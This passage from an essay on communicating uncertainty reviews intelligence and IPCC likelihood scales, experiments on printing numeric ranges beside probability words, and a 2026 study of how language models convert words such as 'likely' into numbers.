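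Critics also fear that a number may give an analyst's guess authority it doesn't deserve. Teigen notes that people see numbers as a sign of measurement and expertise. The DIA survey gives this worry some support. Most of the readers who replied favoured percentages and believed that these increased their confidence in the information and in the agency's judgement. The agency took this as a reason to continue, but adding a percentage to a judgement doesn't improve the evidence behind it, so the extra confidence may be unjustified.

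Kent's office faced this problem when officials insisted on a table showing how a foreign power might divide a future nuclear stockpile among weapons that didn't exist yet. The office feared someone would separate the table from its written warnings, so it printed a warning in red across the numbers that they rested on assumptions. A confidence rating serves a similar purpose today, but only if it stays with the number when somebody copies the judgement into a briefing.

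Some of the resistance has more to do with how analysts see their work. Dhami and colleagues cite the attitude that analysis is an art and that analysts aren't mathematicians. Yet a 1975 CIA handbook reported that getting analysts to switch from words to numbers was relatively easy. Support from others in their offices may have been harder to get. A CIA analyst told Marchio that he took a statistics course in the 1970s and returned to find that nobody in his office supported using what he had learned.

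## The IPCC's likelihood scale and how readers understand it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, makes thousands of claims in each major report. In its first two reports, each team of authors described how certain a claim was in its own way. The panel tried to standardise this language for its third report, in 2001. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the present scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, which authors also used for the sixth report.

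| Label | Probability | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | main scale |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | extra |
| Very likely | 90–100% | main scale |
| Likely | 66–100% | main scale |
| More likely than not | above 50 to 100% | extra |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | main scale |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | main scale |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | main scale |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | extra |
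| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | main scale |

Most of these ranges are nested, so an event with a 97% chance is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at the same time. In the intelligence lexicons, a probability normally has only one label.

Nesting the ranges makes sense if "likely" is meant as a minimum. An author may be sure that the chance of something is above 66% without knowing whether it is 80% or 97%. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" is correct either way. If the range stopped at 90%, an author who used the word would also be claiming that the chance was no higher than 90%, and may have no evidence for that.

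Readers probably take "likely" to mean a chance below 90%, although the IPCC's range for the word also includes the higher chances it calls "very likely". They tend to assume that the IPCC would have written "very likely" if it could. In the same way, if someone says that some of the guests have arrived, we assume that others haven't, although the sentence would still be true if everyone were there. In 2012, Budescu and his colleagues suspected that most people would find the nested ranges confusing, but they had no data on this.

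The problem is worse at the low end. An author may correctly call the collapse of an ice sheet "unlikely" whether its probability is 30% or 1 in 1,000. The latter also qualifies as "exceptionally unlikely", but a reader who sees only "unlikely" cannot tell from the definition which one the author means.

### Likelihood and confidence

Like intelligence analysts, the IPCC's authors rate their confidence in a finding separately from its likelihood. They rate confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how consistent it is.

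Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to treat confidence as a probability. In the fourth report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but later reports use the phrase without a number.

IPCC authors can use the likelihood and confidence scales in the same sentence, which the American intelligence directive forbids. They can also leave out the confidence level of a finding that has a likelihood label if their confidence is high or very high. A reader who doesn't know this rule could easily think that the authors hadn't assessed the evidence.

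### How authors choose a label

Each chapter's team of authors has to agree on a label. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that team members write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to settle on one view and become overconfident in it. The team then rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. What it then reports depends mainly on how much it knows about the quantity.

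| What the team knows | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Little, because the quantity is ambiguous or the processes are poorly understood | The ratings for evidence and agreement |
| Whether the quantity will rise or fall, but not by how much | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range for it | The likelihood of that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
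| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood label, with high or very high confidence |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, with high or very high confidence |

Authors shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea. They should say instead that the evidence is weak or agreement is low. If they know enough to give a range such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they report the range without the label. They must also explain in the chapter how they reached their judgement.

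In its fifth report, for example, the IPCC said that greenhouse gases "likely" caused between 0.5 and 1.3 °C of warming from 1951 to 2010. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) traces the figure to two studies, each of which gave 90% ranges for the warming. The IPCC's authors took the narrowest range that covered both, to one decimal place. A 90% range would normally be "very likely", but they chose "likely" to allow for uncertainty that the studies had left out. For instance, both studies had to estimate how far climate models might be wrong, and they did so in different ways.

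Such a downgrade is a matter of judgement, since there is no formula for how much uncertainty justifies changing "very likely" to "likely". The nested ranges make it safer, because "likely" is still correct if the true probability is 90%.

Governments then have to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. O'Reilly (2022), in *Uncertainty*, describes the 2021 meeting on the sixth report's volume on physical science, where Saudi Arabia repeatedly challenged wording that wasn't on the official scales. Its delegate objected to "dominant" and argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely". The IPCC's scale actually defines "more likely than not" as "more than 50%". O'Reilly thinks authors may use more of the official language partly because they expect such challenges.

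Germany's delegate asked why the summary called it "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface, instead of stating this as a fact. The authors replied that natural variability could be large in the near term or at low levels of warming. The scale has no label for complete certainty, but under the guidance, authors can state a finding as a fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

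Middling levels of confidence and likelihood were the most common in the physical science volume of the IPCC's fifth report, according to The Conversation's *Hablemos claro sobre cambio climático*. One reason is that the volume covers thousands of observations about the climate, many of which are less certain than the human contribution to warming.

### Testing the scale on the public

Budescu and his colleagues published three studies of how the public reads these labels, in 2009, 2012 and 2014. In the first two, they found that Americans misinterpreted the labels. Participants in the 2009 study gave a best estimate and a range of probabilities for each label. In 2012, the researchers dropped the question about ranges to shorten the questionnaire and survey more people.

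The 2012 experiment used a nationally representative sample of Americans and two sentences for each label. People read the labels as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers also varied widely, and the differences were linked to their political ideology and beliefs about climate change. When a sentence gave the label with its numeric range, people distinguished the labels better, agreed more with one another and gave answers closer to the official definitions. These improvements didn't depend on ideology or environmental views.

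The researchers treated answers of exactly 0 or 100% as missing, although 100% is an acceptable reading of "very likely" and 0% of "very unlikely". Leaving out these answers moves the averages inwards and could exaggerate the pull towards 50%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with every answer included, people who saw the numbers still distinguished the labels best.

The 2014 study was much larger, with 25 samples from 24 countries and questionnaires in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each, they gave a best estimate of the probability, and the lowest and highest values they thought the sentence was meant to convey.

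The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two formats. One group read the sentences as they appear in the reports, along with the IPCC's table of definitions. The other group saw the range in the sentence itself. For example, one sentence described more frequent heat waves and heavy rain as "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In every sample, people read the labels as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. People who saw the numbers in the sentence came closer to the official definitions, distinguished the labels better and gave narrower ranges. Their readings were also more alike across languages. This makes sense because a translator may not find a word that means exactly what "likely" means in English, but "greater than 66%" is easy to translate.

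Both groups had the table of definitions but either didn't look at it or didn't apply it, so the IPCC can't solve the problem just by publishing one. Someone reading a real report has even less reason to consult the table than a participant who has just been given it.

### How often readers agree with the definitions

Budescu also reports a consistency rate, the share of people's estimates that fall within the range a lexicon assigns to the label. For British and Australian readers of the eight sentences, the rate was 26% with the IPCC's ranges and around 40% with ranges that Ho and colleagues had derived from the everyday usage of the study's American participants.

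These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how wide the ranges are. Someone who picked numbers at random between 0 and 100% would land in the IPCC's range 10% of the time for "very likely" and 34% of the time for "likely". If any number in a label's full range counts as correct, even where the ranges overlap, the average across the four labels would be about 22%, so 26% is barely better than chance by this measure.

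But this doesn't mean that people were guessing, because the rate counts a near miss as a failure. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 88% scores no better than one who takes it to mean 20%. In Kucharski's quiz, the average for "highly likely" was about 85%. If people read "very likely" in about the same way, a typical reader's answer will fall just outside the official range every time.

Budescu attributes the low consistency rate to the ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", which he considers much too narrow and too close to the ends of the scale. Widening them would raise the rate almost automatically. But Ho and colleagues' ranges don't overlap, so a wider range for "very likely" leaves less room for "likely". Their higher score therefore can't come from making every range wider.

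He recommended that the IPCC base its ranges on ordinary usage, stop them from overlapping, and print a range every time a label appears. Authors who know more could then narrow the range. For example, if "likely" normally meant 60–85%, they could write "likely (65–75%)". He would keep the seven main labels, even though the negative ones can make readers think that scientists disagree.

### How authors understand their own scale

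IPCC authors don't always follow the official ranges either. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts working on the sixth round of reports. The experts gave lower and upper limits for "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. They did this for the phrases alone and for sentences from IPCC reports.

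The table shows how often the experts' whole range fell within the official one. This test is stricter than Budescu's consistency rate, which uses only a single estimate. An expert who put "likely" at 60–90% would fail the stricter test.

| Label | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

Medium confidence widened the experts' ranges and moved them towards 50%. According to the guidance, it shouldn't have, because "likely" means 66–100% whatever the confidence level. But the experts' reaction is understandable, because if a study gives an event a 90% chance and you don't fully trust it, your own estimate will probably be lower. The guidance doesn't explain how a reader should combine the two labels.

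The survey reached a limited group. Of the 346 experts who opened it, many skipped questions, and some may have been new to the IPCC. At one point, the survey paper also mistakenly gives the range for "very likely" as 66–100%, which is the range for "likely".

In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood (2020) interviewed authors from three IPCC special reports, which covered 1.5 °C of warming, land, and the oceans and ice. The interviews supported the philosopher Wüthrich's earlier argument that authors differ in how they understand the relationship between the confidence and likelihood scales.

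Authors could mean two different things by saying that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" shrunk in every month of the year since 1979. Some would be expressing how certain they are that this is true. They treat a likelihood label as a confidence level for findings with numerical evidence. Others would be reporting only what a statistical analysis or a set of models had found, and would use the confidence scale to say whether they believed it.

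Suppose an analysis gives a 95% chance that the ice has shrunk, but the team has doubts about the data. An author who uses the likelihood term to express personal certainty might downgrade the finding to "likely", while one who uses it to report the analysis would keep "very likely" and add "medium confidence". The two authors may have the same opinion of the evidence, but readers will see different probabilities.

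Janzwood's interviewees also described time pressure, weak oversight and little emphasis on this part of the work. Meanwhile, the use of likelihood, confidence and evidence terms in the summaries for policymakers has grown from an average of 4.3 per page in the fourth report to about 11 in the special reports on land and on the oceans.

### What kind of probability "likely" describes

Even if all authors used the scales the same way, the numbers behind the labels wouldn't always measure the same thing. Dethier shows that some of the numbers come from classical statistics and others from Bayesian statistics, and the two define a 90% range differently.

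In classical statistics, the range is called a confidence interval, a term unrelated to the IPCC's confidence scale. The 90% describes the method: if researchers repeated the study many times, about 90% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. In Bayesian statistics, researchers start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value, and update it with the data. The resulting 90% range has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the prior.

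The estimate of 0.5–1.3 °C of greenhouse warming came from classical confidence intervals. The fifth report also said that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would "likely" warm the planet by 1.5–4.5 °C, an estimate that came from Bayesian studies.

The IPCC's sixth report combined Bayesian and classical statistics to estimate how much humans had warmed the planet by 2010–2019. A Bayesian study gave 0.89–1.17 °C, a classical one gave 0.92–1.30 °C, and a third study gave 0.94–1.22 °C. The report chose 0.8–1.3 °C, which covers all three ranges, and called it "likely". Because that range draws on both kinds of statistics, "likely" can't simply mean a Bayesian probability or a classical confidence level here.

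The fifth report explains that in some of its findings "very likely" means that a classical test rejected the opposite claim at the 10% level, so if the opposite claim were true, evidence this strong would turn up at most 10% of the time. Suppose scientists apply this test to 100 claims, only 10 of which are true. They will wrongly accept about 9 of the 90 false claims. Even if they accept all 10 true ones, only 10 of the 19 claims they accept will be true, or about 53%. Yet all 19 would count as "very likely", which the table defines as 90–100%.

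A test result alone doesn't give the probability that a finding is true. This example assumes that most of the claims tested are false. But physicists had good reason to expect greenhouse gases to warm the planet before anyone ran these tests, so the probability for such a finding could be well above 90%.

Printing "90–100%" beside "very likely" therefore wouldn't show readers whether the range describes the error rate of a method or the probability that the claim is true. Two readers could remember the range and still draw different conclusions from it.

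Dethier proposes that we read the IPCC's likelihoods more modestly, as scores for how well a claim fits the evidence according to the best available method. On this view, IPCC authors can compare studies without deciding which kind of statistics is right. But the score isn't necessarily a probability that people can use to make decisions. For example, a city deciding whether a higher sea wall is worth the money needs the probability of a flood.

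One could object that the IPCC's likelihoods are its authors' own degrees of belief, especially when they have used their judgement to downgrade "very likely" to "likely". Dethier would count the downgrade as part of the best available method, and he points out that the priors in the Bayesian studies don't necessarily belong to the IPCC's authors. His reply is fair where the authors pass on a study's result. It is less convincing where they change the label, because their own doubts about the studies then determine which label readers see.

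### The next report

The IPCC is working on its seventh assessment report, apparently with the same scales. *Background material* (IPCC, 2026), which a steering committee wrote for two workshops in February 2026 and the panel hasn't endorsed, still refers to the 2010 guidance on confidence. One workshop was to consider how systematic reviews could improve the way authors assess uncertainty, so the guidance may yet change. But the report is already well under way, with expert review of the first draft on physical science scheduled for 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

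The IPCC kept the same guidance for its fifth and sixth reports so that they would be consistent. This is a good reason not to redefine "very likely", since readers could no longer compare a new finding with an old one that used the same label. But the IPCC could still include the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (90–100%)", without changing what the label means.

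## What happens when the numbers are printed beside the words

Many readers don't look up what a likelihood label means, even when the definition is one click away. Wintle and colleagues showed this with eight sentences from published American intelligence reports, including one about whether the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep getting worse. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The researchers randomly assigned their 924 participants, just over half of them Australians, to one of four formats:

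1. The control group saw only the words.
2. The table group could click a link to open the official American ranges in a new window.
3. The tooltip group could hover over a label with the mouse to see its range.
4. The brackets group saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". This is called the bracketed format.

From the lowest and highest probabilities that each person gave for a sentence, the researchers calculated how much that person's range overlapped with the official one:

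overlap = (smaller upper limit − larger lower limit) / (larger upper limit − smaller lower limit)

If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points (5–15%) and together span 19 (1–20%), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. If the ranges don't meet, the result is negative. A reader who answers 30–50% gets (20 − 30) / (50 − 5), or −22%.

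| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the bracketed format made a large difference. In the table group, 47% opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. In the tooltip group, 46% said they had used the tooltip, although the instructions pointed it out. The overlap was higher among people who used these features, at 44% for the table and 49% for the tooltip, but still well below 66%. These users may also have been more careful readers already.

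The overlap formula lowers the score of anyone who gives a narrower range than the official one, so an overlap of 66% doesn't necessarily mean that people misunderstood a third of what they read. Someone who reads "very unlikely (5–20%)" and reasonably takes it to mean 10–15% scores only 5/15, or 33%.

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) therefore measure the share of the reader's own range that lies inside the official one. The reader who answers 10–15% scores 100%, and the one who answers 1–15% scores 10/14, or 71%. The measure is lenient for people who give a single number, since any number inside the official range scores 100%. When they applied it to Wintle and colleagues' data, agreement was higher in every format, but the effect of the format was the same.

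The best estimates are easier to interpret. The four official ranges are 20 points wide on average, so random answers would fall inside them about 20% of the time. The control group's answers did so 59% of the time, which suggests that the American ranges are fairly close to ordinary usage. People did much worse with the IPCC's ranges, scoring barely better than chance.

People can score well in the bracketed format by copying the numbers in front of them. That is enough to correct a misunderstanding of the definition, but it doesn't show that they would make better decisions. People also used their own sense of the word to choose a number. Even in the brackets group, their estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" tended to be further from 50% than the midpoints of the official ranges.

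### Words, numbers or both

If readers need to see the numbers, the words may be unnecessary. Wintle and colleagues had no group that saw only numbers, but Mandel and Irwin did in their experiment with the NATO scale. Participants first saw NATO's table of labels. They then read about 1,000 displaced civilians and an analyst's forecast, which came in one of three forms:

- "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive."
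- The same sentence, with "a 60%–90% chance" in parentheses after "likely".
- A sentence that gave only the 60–90% chance.

Other participants read that the event was "unlikely", that it had a 10–40% chance, or that half of the civilians would die. The table below covers the participants who had seen NATO's full table, including its numeric ranges.

| Measure | Words only | Words and range | Range only |
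|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates inside NATO's range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Average share of the reader's range inside NATO's | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Best estimates between 49% and 51% | 37% | 9% | 6% |

Leaving out the range reduced agreement a lot, while leaving out the word made no clear difference. Even among people who read only "a 60–90% chance" or "a 10–40% chance", about three in ten gave a best estimate outside the range. They had no word to misinterpret, so the likely causes are inattention, trouble with the question or their own views about the civilians. About 19% of all participants also gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest values. In this sample, 70% agreement may be close to the best any format could achieve.

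The large number of 50% answers in the words-only group is harder to explain. The median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, although most surveys put the two words about 50 points apart. Mandel and Irwin note that 11% of this group gave 50% as their best estimate and left no gap between their lowest and highest values. They suggest these people may be unable to translate words into probabilities at all.

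The wording of the forecast could also have led people to answer 50%. It said that half of the civilians would survive or die, so someone unsure what the question meant could easily have given that number. People in the two groups that saw numbers had a percentage to use instead. The results without the 50% answers are therefore safer to rely on. When Mandel and Irwin removed those answers, the medians for both words fell inside NATO's ranges, but agreement was still better in the groups that saw numbers.

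They also tested whether putting numbers in the table of definitions helps. Half of the words-only group saw NATO's labels in order but without ranges. Their best estimates agreed with NATO's scale about as well as those of people who had just seen the ranges. Slightly less of the range they gave fell inside NATO's, at 33% compared with 40%. An organisation that adds percentages to the legend of its risk matrix but not to its reports should therefore expect only a small improvement in how readers understand the labels.

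Other studies suggest that the word can mislead readers even when a number follows it. Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment by Knapp and colleagues (2016) on the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some people read a frequency word with a number, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others read only the number. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the word overestimated them far more.

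The difference probably depends on how far the official meaning is from the ordinary one. NATO's 60–90% is close to what most people mean by "likely", but the official meaning of "common" in European drug leaflets is far lower than readers expect, so the word and the number conflict. We should expect a similar conflict for "rare (0.01–0.1%)". Adding the number is still better than using the word alone. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than those who also saw numbers, especially when the probability was low.

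### "Unlikely (20%)" and "20% (unlikely)"

A reader can repeat a printed number correctly and still imagine the wrong event. Psychologists test for this by asking people to name an outcome that fits a label, as Juanchich and colleagues did with sea-level rise. In Teigen's example, 100 batteries last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and people say that a battery "can" last 3.5 hours even if only 5–10 of them lasted that long.

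When the sentence includes a number, the task has a correct answer. If 20 of 100 batteries lasted three hours or more, someone completing the sentence "there is a 20% chance that a battery will last at least..." should say three hours.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding 'Unlikely (20% Likelihood)' or '20% Likelihood (Unlikely)' Outcomes*, compared the word, the number and both orders of the two. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises what people chose:

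| Wording | Outcomes people chose |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | More often at the very end of the range or beyond it |
| Unlikely (20% chance) | More often at the very end of the range or beyond it |
| 20% chance | Mostly below the correct value |
| 20% chance (unlikely) | About evenly above and below the correct value |

People apparently gave the most weight to whichever came first, the word or the number. When "unlikely" came first, the number after it didn't stop them from choosing outcomes that never happened in the data. Wintle and colleagues couldn't have detected this problem in their experiment, because they asked people for probabilities rather than outcomes. A reader who sees "unlikely (20%)" might give 20% as the probability and still not prepare for the event.

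People also erred with the number alone, choosing outcomes that were not extreme enough. An earlier paper on the same question, *'Unlikely' Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About 'Unlikely (20% Chance)' Outcomes?*, found that people preferred high values when shown both the word and the number, yet their estimates were more accurate than with the number alone. This is possible if their estimates with the number alone were further off in the other direction.

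Jenkins and colleagues recommend putting the number first, according to Teigen. This is an easy change to the bracketed format, although the evidence covers only one figure, 20%. An official range such as 20–45% is less precise, so readers might still rely mainly on the word.

The format also affects how people judge a forecaster when an "unlikely" event happens. *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) found that forecasters lost the least credibility when they had given only a number, either a single figure or a range. They lost more when they had given both the word and a number. This would make sense if people take "unlikely" to mean that the event won't happen. The finding also gives intelligence analysts who fear blame a reason to use numbers.

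The format seems to have mattered less before the outcome was known. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* reports no effect at that stage on credibility or on decisions about whether to evacuate.

### Ranges fitted to readers

In the bracketed format, readers have to accept the organisation's definition of a word. An organisation could instead change its definitions to match what readers already think the words mean. Ho and colleagues tested two ways to do this.

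The first uses people's best estimates. The researchers plot how many people gave each number for "very unlikely" and for "unlikely", and put the border between the two labels where the curves cross. Below the border, more people gave the number for "very unlikely" than for "unlikely", and above it the reverse is true.

The second uses membership functions, which show how well each probability fits a label. For one reader, "very unlikely" might fit best at 10% and not at all at 0% or 25%, while "unlikely" might fit best at 20% and not at all at 10% or 40%. Between 10% and 20%, the first curve falls as (25 − *p*) / 15 and the second rises as (*p* − 10) / 10. Both equal 0.6 at 16%, which is this reader's border between the two labels. To build a lexicon, the researchers average everyone's curves for each label, then find where the averages cross.

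They applied both methods to American answers from Budescu's international study of the IPCC's labels:

| Label | IPCC | From best estimates | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

In both new lexicons, an event with a 46% chance counts as "likely", although it will probably not happen. The lexicons have only four labels and none for the middle of the scale, so the border between "unlikely" and "likely" has to fall somewhere near 50%. Adding a label such as "about even" would raise the lower limit of "likely". Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges depend on how many labels there are and whether one of them covers the middle.

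The new ranges fit British and Australian readers' estimates better than the IPCC's ranges did. Those derived from membership functions fit better than those derived from best estimates, but still contained only 50% of the British best estimates and 45% of the Australian ones. The ranges derived from best estimates contained 44% and 41%.

Ho and colleagues then had 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rate how well probabilities from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 points, fitted eight labels. They tested the resulting lexicons on 27 British analysts. The British analysts' readings matched the lexicon based on membership functions 79% of the time, the one based on best estimates 58%, the official British lexicon 56% and the official American one 53%.

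Some of this advantage may come from how the researchers measured it. The American ranges for the lowest and highest labels, 1–5% and 95–99%, contain no multiple of ten. If the researchers took the best-fitting multiple of ten as each analyst's reading, no reading could have fallen within either range.

Wintle and colleagues used the same two methods to build their own lexicon from the answers that their much larger public sample gave for labels without sentences. Their lexicon was closer to the official American ranges than the Canadian analysts' was. Many participants had just seen those ranges in the main experiment, but their answers didn't differ significantly from the control group's, so seeing the ranges probably doesn't explain the closer match.

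Wintle and colleagues' participants put "likely" at 75% on average, which is above Ho and colleagues' first range for the word and at the top of the second. A lexicon fitted to one group of readers can therefore fit another group badly, especially if the two lexicons contain different labels. Ho and colleagues recommend a separate lexicon for each field, but someone who reads reports from several fields would then have to remember several meanings for the same word.

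### Why this fails at the extremes

Readers' own ranges are least useful for very small and very large probabilities, because an organisation that adopts them loses the words it needs for a 1% risk. In Ho and colleagues' study, "remote chance" best fitted a probability of 23% on average for the Canadian analysts and 17% for the British ones. For "very unlikely" ("highly unlikely" in the British survey), the averages were 19% and 18%. The Canadian curves for "remote chance" and "very unlikely" were so similar that the researchers treated the two as synonyms. They did the same with "very likely" and "almost certainly".

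The method can't find a border at 1% if people rate probabilities in steps of ten points. Wintle and colleagues averaged their curves at every fifth point, which is still too coarse. Because "very unlikely" is the lowest term, its range extends to zero. In Ho and colleagues' lexicons, the phrase covers both a 15% risk and a 1-in-10,000 risk.

A fitted lexicon can therefore score well even when communication fails. Suppose a writer thinks an accident has a 0.1% chance and calls it "very unlikely", and a reader takes this to mean 8%. Both numbers are within the 0–15% range, so the reading counts as a success, although the reader expects 80 times as many accidents as the writer does.

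Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for 0–5% or even 0–1%. Readers would have to learn that these words mark the bottom of a fine scale, and a list of more than seven labels may be hard to remember. Numbers allow finer distinctions. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can accurately distinguish 9 to 12 levels of numerical probability, whereas people usually come up with only five or six words for probabilities.

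### The case for words and the case for numbers

People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them as numbers. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of tweets in which the US National Weather Service used words for 99.9% of its probabilistic forecasts. Weather forecasters are used to working with numerical probabilities, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain this.

A writer can avoid implying false precision, one objection to using numbers instead of words, by giving a range. Teigen reports that the preference for numbers weakens when the probability is not known precisely, and cites studies of weather and climate forecasts in which people trusted a single predicted value less than a range.

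The bracketed range in "unlikely (20–45%)" only defines the word, however, and readers may mistake it for an estimate that the probability lies between 20% and 45%. Mandel and Irwin see this as another reason to drop the words and let writers choose their own ranges.

Readers often assume that every value in a range is equally likely, and they tend to interpret ranges in line with their existing views. Mandel and Irwin note that adding a best estimate, as in "10–40%, most likely 20%", reduces these differences in interpretation. Printing both limits is also better than printing one. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which people read the IPCC's labels as further from 50% when the brackets contained "0–33%" rather than "< 33%".

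Giving only an upper or lower limit can also affect whether readers focus on why something would happen or why it wouldn't, as the word "unlikely" does. In an experiment that Teigen describes, people who read that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size mostly gave reasons why it would melt. Those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down.

Words convey advice better than numbers do. In Teigen and Brun's treatment experiment, nearly everyone recommended the treatment after the positive phrase, only a third did after the negative one, and 58% did after seeing a number. A doctor who wants to guide a patient may therefore have good reason to use words, while an intelligence analyst or risk assessor who is supposed to leave the decision to someone else has good reason to avoid them.

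In both Wintle and colleagues' experiment and Mandel and Irwin's, people with weaker numerical skills agreed less with the official meanings. This suggests that using an official list of words still requires some skill with numbers, although some organisations also defend words as easier for people who struggle with numbers. The results combine several formats, so they don't show which one suits these readers best.

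Finally, words are quicker to produce than numbers. Mandel and Irwin accept words where speed matters more than clarity. In those cases, they think an official list of terms is better than none, because it can keep writers away from the vaguest expressions. They cite a study of radiologists in which the most frequently used phrases tended to have the widest range of meanings.

In Canada, Barnes's intelligence analysts worried that percentages would look as if someone had calculated them. According to Wintle and colleagues, the compromise was to write a label followed by a number of tenths, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts got used to this, and Barnes reported that the numbers drew more attention to their estimates. But such a scale has nothing between 0/10 and 1/10, so a 4% risk would round to zero.

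## How language models read and use likelihood labels

People now use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft and summarise assessments. A person may read "unlikely" in a text that a model wrote, or a model may summarise a report in which a person used the word.

A model may attach a different number to a word than people do. It may also use "likely" in answers that are right much more or less often than the word suggests. A model can make one of these errors without the other. For example, it could take "likely" to mean 70%, as most people do, and still use the word in answers that are right only 40% of the time.

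### The number a model gives for a word

In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues reported testing 19 models on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models came from six companies and ranged from small ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In each prompt, the researchers gave one expression with no sentence around it and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the event it described would happen. In one version of the prompt they asked for only a number, and in the other they also asked for a short explanation. They sent each version to each model ten times and compared the answers with the averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from studies of people.

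On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers for the other expressions. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. The models' figure is close to the higher of the two common human readings. The prompt may have encouraged this higher reading, because it described 50 as a coin flip. If a reviewer writes "possible" to mean "we can't rule this out", a model that reads the word this way could take it to mean roughly an even chance.

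The paper's abstract describes an upward bias for negative expressions such as "unlikely", but the models gave higher numbers than people for both negative and positive expressions. The gap was about 2 points larger for negative expressions, with a p-value of 0.05, meaning a difference this large would turn up about one time in 20 if there were no real difference. This difference wasn't significant when the models also had to explain their answers. The results section's description of the extra bias as "suggestive rather than established" is fairer than the abstract's.

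Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overall upward shift may come from the age of the human data. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 in Mosteller and Youtz's data but about 92 in Kucharski's recent quiz. For "probable" and "improbable", however, the total is 91 for the models, 84 in the older data and 85 in the quiz. Whatever the cause, a shift of a few points is small compared with the disagreement between people.

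The test tells us little about very small probabilities, because it didn't include "rare" or "remote" and allowed only whole numbers.

Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it made the models differ more from one another. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50%, and once at 90%. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt.

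Petridis and colleagues warn that readers will underestimate the probability that a model's wording stands for. Suppose a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and the reader takes it to mean 19%. A reader told that "side effects are unlikely" will worry too little, and one told that "recovery is unlikely" will be too pessimistic. The warning assumes that a model uses a word for the same probability it gives when asked to put a number on that word.

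### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues ran a round-trip test. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If a model described 43 as "about even" and then converted "about even" to 50, the error was 7 points. Each model made 150 round trips.

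Some error is unavoidable if a model gives only a few different numbers. A model that uses *k* numbers can minimize its average error by dividing the scale into *k* equal parts and answering with the middle of the part that contains the correct value. Each part is 100/*k* wide, and a random point in it is on average a quarter of that width from the middle, so the lowest possible average error is 25/*k*. For example, a model that always answers 50 has *k* = 1 and an average error of 25.

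| Model | Different numbers given | Lowest achievable error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
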